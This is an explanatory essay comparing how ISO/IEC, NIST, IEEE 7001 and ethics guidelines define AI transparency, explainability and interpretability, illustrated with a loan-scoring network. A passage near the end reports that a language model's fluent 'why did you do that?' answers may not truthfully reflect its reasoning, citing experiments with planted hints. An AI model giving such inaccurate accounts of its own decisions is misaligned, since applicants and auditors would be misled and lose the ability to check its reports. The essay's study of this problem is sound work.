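"Interpretability" has another sense in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reconstruct the computations inside a network that nobody designed to be readable. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* compares their methods to those of the life sciences: they look for patterns, divide the system into working parts, locate those parts and manipulate them experimentally.

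For the lender's network, researchers might first look for a pattern of internal activity that is strong whenever a file contains missed payments. This would prove little, because the pattern might instead track low income, which often occurs with missed payments. They would therefore suppress the pattern and run the same file again. If the refusal became an acceptance, and suppressing other patterns of similar strength did not change the decision, they would have good evidence that this pattern contributed to the refusal. They could then trace which inputs produce it and which later calculations use it.

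This differs from fitting a simple model to the network's results, because the researchers intervene in the network's computation. If the network relied on postcodes instead of income, suppressing a pattern that represents income should make little difference. Their account can still be incomplete, since they might find the part that handles missed payments but overlook another that combines income with address. What they learn from one group of applicants also may not hold for the rest.

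The work can also take far more time and labour than other ways of explaining AI. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers gain a deeper and more holistic understanding of the system in return. The effort would hardly be worthwhile for a single refused loan, but it might be for a network that decides millions of applications.

In Lipton's terms, these researchers are trying to make a network decomposable after training. Even if they fully succeeded, the network would not be simulatable, because a person couldn't work through a million multiplications. It also would not be interpretable in Rudin's sense, because nobody constrained its form. A company can therefore truthfully say it does interpretability research while selling a model that is not interpretable under either definition.

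## How ISO/IEC and NIST define the terms

A bank that requires a supplier's system to be "transparent" needs a single meaning for the word, and its contract could cite a published definition from ISO/IEC or NIST. In these definitions, "transparency" mostly means supplying information, while other terms refer to understanding a result. *Ethically Aligned Design* does not make this distinction. It calls a system transparent if someone can discover how and why it made a decision.

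### The basic vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 provides a common vocabulary for other AI standards (ISO/IEC, 2022). Under this standard, a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". For example, a lender's AI system meets the definition if the relevant stakeholders can get the appropriate documents, even if the lender doesn't check that anyone has understood them.

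"Appropriate" and "relevant" leave a lot to the lender's judgement. A note to the definition lists performance, limitations, design choices and data sources as examples of what the information might cover. According to another note, some disclosures violate security, privacy or confidentiality, which would be a reason to withhold the namesake's debts in the mixed file case. "Stakeholder" covers anyone a decision affects and anyone who believes it affects them. The refused applicant is therefore a stakeholder, but does not fit easily into any of the five groups in Ethically Aligned Design.

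ISO/IEC treats an organization's transparency separately, as how it communicates its activities and decisions. A lender with a transparent system could still fall short of this if, for instance, it published everything about its network but refused to say why it stopped using the scorecard.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is explainable if it can present the "important factors influencing the AI system results" so that people understand them. The AI Governance Handbook's *Glossary of AI Governance Terms* has the same wording. The scorecard meets this definition because it shows the line "missed payments −80", but the network does not as long as nobody can list the factors behind its refusals.

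ISO/IEC has begun two amendments to the standard, but so far the definition of transparency is unchanged. The first amendment, on generative AI, went to a vote between August and November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The draft adds terms such as "foundation model" and "prompt", but none to the clause on trustworthiness, which contains the definition of transparency. Its European version is planned for publication on 17 March 2027. ISO/IEC started work on the second amendment in October 2025.

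### Explainability in TS 6254

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. ISO/IEC acknowledges in the introduction that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". It uses "explainability" throughout, noting that some people call the same concept "interpretability", and does not distinguish the two. It explicitly excludes transparency from the concept.

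A system is explainable under TS 6254 if it enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The behaviour can be a single decision or a statistical pattern across many. ISO/IEC 22989 requires the system to express the factors, but under TS 6254 it is enough that people can find the reasons by examining the system. A readable scorecard can therefore qualify without any written explanation. The lender must still specify the audience, because a chart that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant.

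ISO/IEC accepts two kinds of reason for a decision. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing it, whether or not that information affected the system.

This matters for the network that refused people by postcode while the lender's letters gave "income too low" as the reason. Income did not cause the refusals, so the letters gave no rationale. But if a low income is a sufficient ground for refusing a loan, they gave a justification, and the system would arguably be explainable under TS 6254. The letters would also have high behavioural accuracy, because the income rule reproduced 95% of the refusals. ISO/IEC uses that term for how closely the decisions one would expect from an explanation match the actual ones.

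ISO/IEC acknowledges that an explanation for end users can prioritize comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may be sensible when there are several true explanations and one concerns something the applicant can change. But in the postcode case, applicants would have tried to earn more, and the network would have refused them again.

TS 6254 defines "intrinsic interpretability" but not interpretability in general. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A note adds that access alone is not enough and that a structure with millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. This definition is close to Rudin's use of "interpretable".

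ISO/IEC also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is one from which outsiders can obtain only outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. A secret scorecard is closed even though it is intrinsically interpretable. Publishing a network's weights means it is no longer closed, but it remains opaque. ISO/IEC also uses "post hoc" in a slightly unusual way, to mean after training. An account of a loan-assessment network's general tendencies therefore counts as post hoc even if an engineer writes it before anyone has applied for a loan.

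### A taxonomy of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025, is about transparency alone. It classifies the information that a company might disclose about an AI system into four levels:

- The context level covers effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment.
- The system level includes intended purposes, limitations, logging and risk management.
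- The model level covers the type of model, the features it extracts from the data and how developers built it.
- The dataset level covers where the data came from, their properties and their biases.

Companies can combine documents from different suppliers. If the lender builds its system on an open-source model, it can refer to the developer's description of the model and add its own list of recommended and precluded uses.

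Documentation of this kind might help the applicant with the mixed file a little. The applicant might find the credit agency's name under data provenance and, under limitations, a warning that the agency sometimes confuses people with the same name. But the taxonomy has no heading for the reasons behind a single decision.

A company also doesn't have to disclose every item. ISO/IEC gives examples of information that may be inappropriate to release, such as proprietary source code or how much data labellers were paid. A company can weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. Two lenders could therefore both follow the taxonomy but publish very different amounts of information, although a reader could at least see which headings each had left empty.

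The European standards body CEN approved the text as a European standard without changes. Its national members had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

ISO/IEC isn't quite consistent about what supplying information involves. In one passage of ISO/IEC 12792 the information has to be "made available", while in another the stakeholders "receive" it. TS 6254 reproduces the definition from ISO/IEC 22989 but replaces "made available" with "communicated". If the lender posts its documents on a website the applicant has never heard of, it has made the information available but hardly communicated it. An applicant who does receive the documents doesn't have to understand them for the system to count as transparent.

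### NIST's three questions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

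*Transparency vs. Explainability vs. Interpretability*, a page of notes on the same three questions, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation, which helps with debugging and audits. Interpretability is the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose.

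If the network refuses an application, the lender could answer "what happened" from its decision log, which would show that version 7 processed the file on 3 March and refused it. To answer "how", someone would have to describe the computation in a form that people can follow. The answer to "why" is less clear. A loan officer may understand what the output means, because a low score indicates a high predicted risk of default, but not know which entry in the file lowered the score.

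NIST places the "how and why" in IEEE's test of transparency under explainability and interpretability. A supplier that promised a "transparent" system in IEEE's sense would therefore be promising what NIST calls an explainable and interpretable system.

NIST used the terms differently in a draft taxonomy of AI risk from October 2021, which treated transparency, explainability and interpretability as matters of how people perceive a system (NIST, 2021). A system was transparent if its output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainable if people could easily understand its operations, and interpretable if they could use its output to make a meaningful decision. By 2023, NIST defined transparency in terms of what information is available.

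NIST also warns that an organisation may have to trade interpretability against privacy or predictive accuracy. The right choice depends on the values at stake in each context, so NIST gives no formula for making it.

The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Deleting those would not affect the definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability. NIST could change other passages too, but until it publishes a new version, the 2023 definitions are the ones to cite.

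### Four principles for explanations

In September 2021, a month before the draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) had proposed four principles of explainable AI:

1. Explanation: the system delivers evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
2. Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanations.
3. Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect how the system generated its output.
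4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Because these principles are separate, a system can meet some and not others. A lender that sends each applicant a list of the network's internal values might satisfy the first and third, but hardly the second. The letters that said "income too low" satisfy the first two but fail the third, because the network based its decision on postcode. Under TS 6254, by contrast, a mere justification can count as a reason.

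The fourth principle concerns when to give a result more than how to explain it. If the lender trained its network on people with at least two years of credit history, the network should not score someone whose history began last month. That would protect some applicants from poor guesses. It would probably not help the applicant with the mixed file, because a file containing a stranger's debts looks like any other file with debts.

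### The joint EU-US list

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* was meant to give EU and U.S. officials a shared vocabulary. The first edition, from 2023, has 65 terms, but transparency, explainability and interpretability are not among them. Nor are they among the 41 other terms that the experts postponed because of unfinished legislation or other official processes. The definition of trustworthy AI includes the corresponding adjectives, which come from NIST's list of characteristics, but doesn't explain them.

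The second edition did not fill the gap. It added 13 terms and revised 24, and was released after a meeting in Leuven in April 2024, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024).

The first edition defines traceability as the ability to track a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision making. This tracking runs forwards from the data to the decision. An investigator who starts from a refusal letter works backwards, but needs much the same records.

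In the second edition's entry on opacity, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council calls a system opaque when one or more of its features, such as its processes or the origin of its data, are "unavailable or incomprehensible to all stakeholders". It also says that opacity is usually an antonym of transparency. This implies that a transparent system would have to be comprehensible as well as open to inspection, which is a stricter definition than ISO/IEC's or NIST's.

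However, if the words "to all stakeholders" are taken literally, a lender's secret scorecard isn't opaque, because the lender's own staff can see and understand it. The experts almost certainly didn't intend that, since keeping a system secret from the people it affects is one of the most familiar forms of opacity.

The first edition also quotes a more precise account from the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, which distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency covers how the system works as a whole, structural transparency covers how programmers turned the algorithm into code, and run transparency covers how the program ran in a particular case, including its input data. The refused applicant is asking for run transparency. The experts left this distinction out of the definition the two sides agreed on.

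### A fully documented network that nobody can explain

The table compares the definitions that apply to systems. The entries for the EU-US list are an interpretation, since they treat transparency as the opposite of opacity.

| Definition | What people can see | Who can see it | Is understanding required? | Are individual decisions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, transparency | Appropriate information about the system | Relevant stakeholders | No | Not expressly |
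| ISO/IEC 12792, taxonomy for transparency | Items on context, system, models and datasets | Stakeholders, according to their needs | No | No heading for them |
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | Important factors behind results | Humans in general | Yes | Yes |
| TS 6254, explainability | Reasons for behaviour | A given human audience | Yes | Yes |
| NIST framework, transparency | Information about the system and its outputs | People who interact with it | No | Yes, as to what happened |
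| NIST framework, explainability and interpretability | How and why the system decided | Developers, auditors and users | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, four principles | Evidence or reasons, accurately reflecting the process | Individual users | Yes | Yes |
| EU-US list, opposite of opacity | Processes, data origins, functions, output and behaviour | At least one stakeholder, read literally | Yes | Probably, as output |
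| Ethically Aligned Design, transparency | How and why the system decided | Not specified in the test | Yes | Yes |

The lender could publish everything it has on its neural network, including where the training data came from, the error rates for different groups, the minutes of the meeting that approved the network, and all the weights. Even then, there might be nobody who can tell the refused applicant which facts led to the refusal.

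This system is transparent under ISO/IEC 22989, because the examples in the note are about the system in general and the lender has withheld nothing it knows. The wording does leave some room for the applicant to argue that the reasons for a refusal are "appropriate information" for the person refused. The lender has also supplied information under the headings of ISO/IEC 12792. Under NIST's framework, the system is transparent because the lender can say what happened. It is not explainable, and it is interpretable only to the extent that people know what a refusal means.

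The system fails IEEE's test in Ethically Aligned Design, because nobody can discover why the network refused this applicant. It is also opaque by the EU-US list's definition, because nobody can understand its processes.

NIST's four principles and TS 6254 are about explanations, so neither can be used to determine whether the system is transparent. The network fails the four principles because the applicant gets no reasons for the outcome. Under TS 6254, it is an opaque box even though its weights are public. The lender could still try to make it explainable by citing the missed payments as a justification, without knowing whether they affected the decision. That would be a strange way to explain a decision, which suggests that ISO/IEC's definition of explainability is too broad.

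ISO/IEC's definition can also be stricter than IEEE's test. Another lender might use the scorecard and print the full calculation on every refusal letter, but publish nothing about its data, error rates or approval procedure. Its system would pass IEEE's test because every applicant can discover how and why it decided. It would probably not meet ISO/IEC's definition, because a regulator or a consumer group could not find out how often the scorecard is wrong.

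### Information supplied or understanding achieved

These verdicts differ because transparency can mean either that somebody has supplied information or that somebody has understood the system. ISO/IEC 22989 and NIST's framework use the first meaning, while IEEE's test uses the second. Other organisations also favour the second. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* follows Leslie in treating insight into a model's behaviour as part of transparency. The BAIR Responsible AI Initiative at Berkeley defines transparency as enabling people to understand AI systems well enough to use, trust and adopt them.

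One advantage of the first meaning is that an assessor can check whether the lender has published its error rates and whether they are correct. The lender also controls what it publishes, whereas understanding depends partly on the reader, and it would be odd if a system stopped being transparent because an applicant read the information too quickly.

Separate words are also more informative. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the documented network can be described exactly, as "transparent but not explainable". IEEE's test doesn't distinguish it from a network whose owner publishes nothing, because neither counts as transparent. Yet the published information is useful. If it shows that the network wrongly refuses good borrowers twice as often in one region as in another, a regulator can act on that without an explanation of any single refusal.

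The best argument for the second meaning is that people want information in order to understand something. ISO/IEC accepts understanding as a purpose of transparency. The introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 presents better understanding as the benefit of access to information. But if understanding is only a purpose of transparency and not a condition for it, a lender can comply by publishing 900 pages that no applicant will read. The Court of Justice rejected a similar approach in the Austrian credit case, holding that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough.

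In an example from the Berkeley guide, a product manager learns that her company's assistant gave a healthcare client an incorrect answer with no sources and no sign of uncertainty. She can't explain how it happened or assess the risk, and she might well have been unable to even with complete documentation of the model and its training data.

But a definition that requires understanding has to specify whose understanding counts and how to test it, and it has to require that the explanation be accurate. If the network refused 100 people because of their postcode and the lender asked them why, all 100 might confidently answer "because my income was too low". They would be wrong about the system even though they had understood the letter. This is a particular problem for the Berkeley definition, because a reassuring but false explanation can lead people to trust and adopt a system.

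On balance, ISO/IEC's separate meanings for the terms seem better for contracts and audits, as long as nobody takes "transparent" to mean that applicants will learn why they were refused. A bank could require both documentation under the headings of ISO/IEC 12792 and, for each refusal, an explanation that meets NIST's principles of meaningfulness and accuracy. The supplier of the documented network could provide the documentation but not the explanations, and the bank would find that out before signing the contract.

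## How IEEE 7001 turns transparency into testable levels

IEEE 7001, the technical standard that grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design*, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups of people. The bank could write these levels into its supplier's contract instead of citing a definition. For example, it could require level 3 for users and level 4 for accident investigators, and an assessor could check whether the system reaches both.

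### From the guideline to the standard

The guideline recommended developing standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". IEEE approved a project to do this in December 2016, the same month Version 1 of the guideline appeared, but the work took five years. IEEE (2022) published the result as IEEE 7001-2021 on 4 March 2022. Alan Winfield, who had co-chaired the guideline's committee on general principles, chaired the working group. In a January 2017 blog post, *the infrastructure of life 2*, Winfield (2017) had already described the main design: five groups of people, a range of levels for each, and a way for designers to assess their own systems.

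The standard covers almost any system that makes decisions in response to data, from care robots to chatbots, along with the data used to train it. As one reason for transparency, IEEE gives the example of a credit-scoring system whose mistake leads to the rejection of a loan application. IEEE also quotes the guideline's requirement that the basis of a decision "always be discoverable", but its own general principle is that it should always be possible to *understand* why and how a system behaved as it did. This is more demanding, because an engineer can discover how the credit-scoring system reached a refusal without understanding why.

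IEEE 7001 covers how subsystems interact within a single system, but not the transparency of one system to another. If a lender's AI agent asks another company's agent to summarise a credit file, and that agent attributes a stranger's debts to the applicant, the standard covers the exchange only if the other company's agent counts as part of the lender's system. The standard also sets out what designers have to achieve, without advising them on how to make a system transparent.

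### A transfer of information

In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft of the standard. They doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, so they settle for a workable definition of transparency. The draft defines it as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability, the extent to which non-experts have access to the system's internal state and decision-making, is a subset of transparency.

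Traceability and interpretability, the other two words in the guideline's list, are less prominent. Winfield and colleagues mention traceability as transparency about past events, which helps investigators, and it appears in the draft mainly as logging requirements. They mention interpretability only as one of several concepts that other writers connect with transparency. The scorecard therefore gets credit only for the information it allows the lender to supply, not for being readable in itself. "Explicability" had already disappeared from the guideline in 2019.

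A system can pass the guideline's test but fail this one. If the lender keeps its scorecard in a safe, an auditor could still discover how and why it refused the applicant, but the lender has transferred no information to anyone. The honesty requirement also rules out the letters that gave "income too low" as the reason when the network had based its decision on postcodes. ISO/IEC 22989, by contrast, calls for "appropriate" information and doesn't mention causes.

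The definition became stricter in a later draft, from August 2021. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes it with "truthful" in place of "honest" and with a warning against information that is "technically true" but framed so as to mislead. The postcode lender could truthfully write, "Most of the applicants we refuse have low incomes." The letter would still mislead applicants, who would conclude that their income was the reason. Schor and colleagues found no significant changes relevant to their work between this draft and the published standard. The definition of explainability and the levels for investigators come from the earlier description of the draft, so anyone who needs them for a contract should use the published wording.

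### Five groups and six levels

The non-expert groups are users and the general public, including bystanders. The expert groups are certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The standard again separates certifiers from creators, after the guideline's First Edition had combined them. Designers, manufacturers and operators are meant to apply the standard rather than benefit from it.

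Each level from 1 to 5 is a requirement, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably meets it. Level 1 is what one would expect of a well-designed system at the time, or something its designers could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some required techniques that were still under research in 2021. The table shows the levels for users, first as Winfield and colleagues abbreviate them for robots and then as the August 2021 draft words them for all systems:

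| Level | Robots | All systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity |
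| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and context |

The main change is that level 5 now has a definition. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot can have the interactive simulation without the manual. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. For robots, the draft sets them out as follows:

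| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during the accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

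These levels build up the ethical black box in stages. Level 3 was hard to reach in 2021 because robot logs had no standard format, and level 4 requires access to internal processes that a robot's control system does not normally expose.

For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers first need documents showing how the designers tested the system. At higher levels, they may need the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers get evidence about the company, such as a quality management certificate or an ethical risk assessment (a structured search for the harms a system might cause).

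A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with a decent manual would therefore comply, even if it recorded nothing an investigator could use. Winfield and colleagues recognise this and say it is misleading to describe a system only as "compliant". A supplier should instead report the system's level for each of the five groups.

### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

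The standard has two procedures for producing such a profile. A System Transparency Assessment records what an existing system provides, while a System Transparency Specification sets out what a planned system will need. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product. The assessment example is RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes, face recognition and an online chatbot. The specification example is a robot vacuum cleaner that a company called nextVac wants to develop for hospitals and care homes.

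| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's cleaner, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: manual for parents, interactive online guide | 1 and 2: manual, interactive online guide |
| Public | 1: announces that it is a robot | 1 and 2: lights and sounds, visible sensor locations, public information on stored data |
| Certifiers | 2: toy safety certificate, description of the system and its validation | 3: the same kind of evidence, plus a simulation |
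| Investigators | 2: data log | 3: log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: ethical risk assessment | 4: quality certificate, risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

The bear reaches level 2 for investigators only because its designers are assumed to have accepted a recommendation to add a data recorder. The recommendation came from an earlier ethical risk assessment, which found that the bear logged nothing, so an accident would be almost impossible to investigate.

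In the specification, nextVac also has to explain why it doesn't require higher levels. It doesn't require levels 3 and 4 for users because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and shows them with lights and sounds. It considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary for investigators because the cleaner won't learn. These reasons are useful to a buyer, who can disagree with them. The assessment of the bear gives no such reasons, since it only records the transparency the bear already has.

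The bear's lower levels are odd because it talks to children, who may come to believe that it cares for them, yet it would leave investigators with less information than a vacuum cleaner would. Winfield and colleagues leave the choice of adequate levels to an ethical risk assessment. A company can therefore assess its system's transparency accurately even if that transparency is too low for the harm the system could do.

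### A profile for the lender

The following profile of the lender's neural network is invented for illustration. It adapts the levels written for robots, replacing the sensor data with the credit file.

| Group | Level | What the lender provides | What is missing for a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (applicants) | 1 and 2 | A plain account of how scoring works, and a practice form for invented applicants | An explanation of individual refusals |
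| Public | 2 | A notice that a program scores applications, and a list of the data it stores | Not sought |
| Certifiers | 2 | A description of the network and its test results | A simulation they can run |
| Investigators | 2 | The credit file, time, model version and result for each application | A standard log format, and reasons |
| Lawyers | 2 | A quality certificate and an ethical risk assessment | Processes of ethical governance |

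The standard classifies the refused applicant more clearly than the guideline does. In a fictional credit-scoring scenario from its appendices, which Schor and colleagues reproduce, loan applicants are the users, and they deserve a chance to understand their assessment and to seek redress if the information is incorrect. The applicant with the mixed file is in this position. IEEE recommends levels 1 to 3 for these users, so this lender falls one level short.

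With the scorecard, the lender could reach level 3 by printing the four numbers on the refusal letter. At level 2, the applicant might not learn that the file contained a stranger's debts, even after an hour with the practice form.

### Information offered, not understanding gained

The levels mostly measure what a system offers. An assessor can check that the practice form exists, but the level doesn't depend on whether applicants learn anything from it. The definition does require a "meaningful" form, so the assessor has to judge what would be meaningful to whom. Schor and colleagues interviewed a software engineer with 30 years' experience who raised a serious objection to the idea that the levels are testable. The engineer said it was impossible to answer yes or no to whether a system met level 1, and wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know, and whether they had a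 disability.

Asking people how transparent a system seems would not solve the problem. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how explainable, legible and predictable a robot's behaviour was, and compared people's transparency scores. Explainability had the largest effect, accounting for about 18% of the variation left after removing the other effects, compared with 8% for predictability and 3% for legibility. People's earlier experience with robots accounted for 5%, so the score depends partly on who is asked. It also doesn't measure whether people have understood correctly, so the postcode lender's misleading letters might well score highly.

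Winfield and colleagues discuss the same difficulty, asking whether a log is enough or people need an explanation. They note that a system-generated explanation is an interpretation that could introduce errors, and cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model. Two assessors can at least agree on whether a feature exists, but a bank that cares about understanding would also have to test for it with real people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim advise.

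### What the numbers cannot compare

Level 2 means interactive training material for users and an ethical risk assessment for lawyers, and neither is more transparent than the other. Averaging levels across groups is therefore meaningless. A system with level 4 for lawyers and level 0 for investigators has the same average as one with level 2 for both, but only the second has a log to examine after an accident.

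Even within one group, a higher level isn't always harder to achieve. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build such systems, of whom 31 or 32 rated the difficulty of each level for users. Half found level 2 difficult, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4. Only level 1 (19%) and level 5 (81%) ranked where IEEE's order would put them.

Setting separate levels for each group can also hide a fault that affects several groups. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) proposes assessing a system by which questions each role can get answered, and by where the flow of information breaks down. In a case study of a system that scores candidates, questions from different roles often led back to the same few faults. The company using the system began to log informal decisions, and its supplier had to disclose which candidates had been scored by a human fallback. Similarly,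 in the loan case, the applicant, the investigator and a lawyer all need the agency's record of how it matched names to debts, but a profile of the lender's system wouldn't show that this record was missing. The paper's method does not determine which questions people are entitled to ask, so it would need something like IEEE's list of groups to start from.

### Can a large neural network reach the higher levels?

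Winfield and colleagues say that transparency may be very difficult to design into neural networks, and that several of the higher levels need techniques that were not ready in 2021. The August 2021 draft still describes all the levels as technically feasible. Whether they are depends on what counts as an explanation.

A "why did you just do that?" function is now easy to build, since any current language model will answer the question fluently. If the assessor checks only that the function exists, a lender using such a model can reach level 3 in an afternoon. But the definition requires truthful information, and the experiments with planted hints are a reason not to trust a model's account without checking it. The assessor should therefore rerun the system on altered files to test its answers.

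The same method could help the lender reach level 3 honestly, by telling each applicant which change to the file would have led to a loan. This explanation is brief, true and relevant to the cause, even though nobody understands the network. If the lender also logged these results in a standard format, it could argue that it had recorded reasons and reached level 4 for investigators. An assessor might reasonably reject this, because the log would show that one change would have reversed the result, but not how the network weighed the whole file.

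So a large network can probably reach the higher levels in the modest sense of supplying some true information about causes, but not by fully explaining its reasoning. Winfield and colleagues argue that such systems are worth assessing even when they do badly, because the assessment exposes the gaps.

### Designers' objections and signs of use

Schor and colleagues also interviewed 22 of the survey participants between September and December 2021. They showed each one a scenario from the standard and a transparency level from 1 to 3, all of which IEEE recommends for that scenario. Only four considered the level appropriate, eleven considered it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not consider it appropriate. Responses were least favorable for the credit scenario. One product manager thought general information would only frustrate applicants unless it also told them how to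 improve their score.

These results are less damaging than they look, because IEEE recommends the three levels together and each interviewee judged only one. Someone who sees no point in a simulator for loan applicants might accept it alongside an explanation of the refusal. Most participants also worked in France or elsewhere in Europe, and many came from the researchers' own networks. A more worrying finding for IEEE is that 18 of the 22 used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see.

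There is little evidence that companies have adopted IEEE 7001. The OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use cases, although companies may have used the standard without submitting any. Winfield and colleagues wanted the standard to lead to versions for particular fields, such as healthcare or driverless cars, and regarded these as one sign of success. IEEE's page for the working group lists no other standards and no active projects.

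Researchers and advisers have shown more interest in the standard, though the examples here don't show that any lender has published a profile. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used the standard to design an experimental condition in which a service robot gave people more and better information, supported by gestures and signs. *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes it among the standards to consider under the UK's AI principles. In *AI Watch*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) looked for parts of IEEE's standards and certification criteria that could support the EU's planned AI law.

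### IEEE's transparency certificate

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents as a complement to IEEE 7001. IEEE (2022) states that the programme's transparency criteria are not an IEEE standard. They also work differently from IEEE 7001, defining "ethical transparency" rather circularly as "a contextual set of values pertaining to transparency" that also satisfies a framework of expectations.

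The criteria list six factors that promote transparency, such as good governance and clear information about how a system operates, and three that hinder it: concealing a system's effects, fear of liability, and protecting trade secrets. An initial risk profile places the system in one of three impact classes, with more requirements for higher classes. Assessors then examine evidence such as manuals, logs and audit reports, and score it from 1 to 5.

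Even in the lowest class, people must be able to opt out of using the system and to challenge its decisions effectively. This would help the applicant with the mixed file, and the user levels in IEEE 7001 don't require it. But none of the six positive factors specifically covers the reasons for a single decision, so the applicant might get a complaints procedure without learning why the decision was made.

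The numbers are also easy to confuse. In CertifAIEd, a score of 3 is usually the pass mark, while level 3 for users in IEEE 7001 means the system can explain what it has just done. A supplier that advertises "a 3 for transparency from IEEE" could mean either.

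## How ethics guidelines and laws use the word

IEEE 7001 specifies who gets the information at each level. Many ethics guidelines don't, and laws use "transparency" for several different duties. A lender could therefore follow many transparency rules without telling a refused applicant that missed payments were the reason.

### A count of 84 guidelines

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) investigated whether guidelines on AI were converging on the same principles. It covered 84 documents, each of which came from an institution, was in one of five European languages, and expressed a moral preference for some course of action. There was no single database of such documents, so the researchers searched in stages. They found 27 through four web pages that collect links to guidelines, 28 through Google searches for phrases such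 as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", 17 by following up references, and 12 more by continuing to look until 23 April 2019.

One researcher then attached short labels, called codes, to every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers grouped these into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 (87%), followed by justice and fairness in 68.

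The heading "transparency" combines eight codes: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing. The list includes two of the words IEEE added in 2017, explicability and interpretability, but not the third, traceability. A guideline that called only for good record-keeping by companies might not have counted under this heading, while one that called only for open communication probably would have.

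The figure of 73 also counts documents rather than independent opinions. The 84 include Version 2 and the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and three reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. About 40% of the documents came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

### Disagreement over what to disclose

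Many of the guidelines recommend that companies disclose more information, but they differ greatly on what to disclose. The table lists some of the answers Jobin and colleagues found, with one document they cite for each. The last column applies each answer to the loan case.

| What to disclose | A document cited for it | What the lender might publish |
|---|---|---|
| The use of AI | Toronto Declaration | A notice that a program scores applications |
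| Source code | The Greens' position on robotics and AI | The scoring program |
| The evidence for using AI | Royal College of Physicians' statement on health | Tests of how well the network predicts defaults |
| Limitations | SAP's guiding principles | A warning about people with short credit histories |
| Responsibility for the AI | The Public Voice's Universal Guidelines | The name of whoever approved the network |
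| Investments in AI | Ethically Aligned Design, Version 2 | What the lender spent on the network |
| Possible impact | Sony's ethics guidelines | An estimate of who might lose access to credit |

A lender could publish all seven without giving the applicant a reason for the refusal. Some guidelines do encourage explanations "in non-technical terms", and several apply transparency to automated decisions. Others, however, apply it to the use of data or to people's interactions with a machine.

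The guidelines also differ on why transparency matters. Most present it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Others mention legal reasons or trust, and a few link it to democracy. These purposes can lead to different disclosures. A lender that mainly wants trust might publish its network's good average accuracy, whereas one that wants to reduce harm should disclose which groups the network performs badly for.

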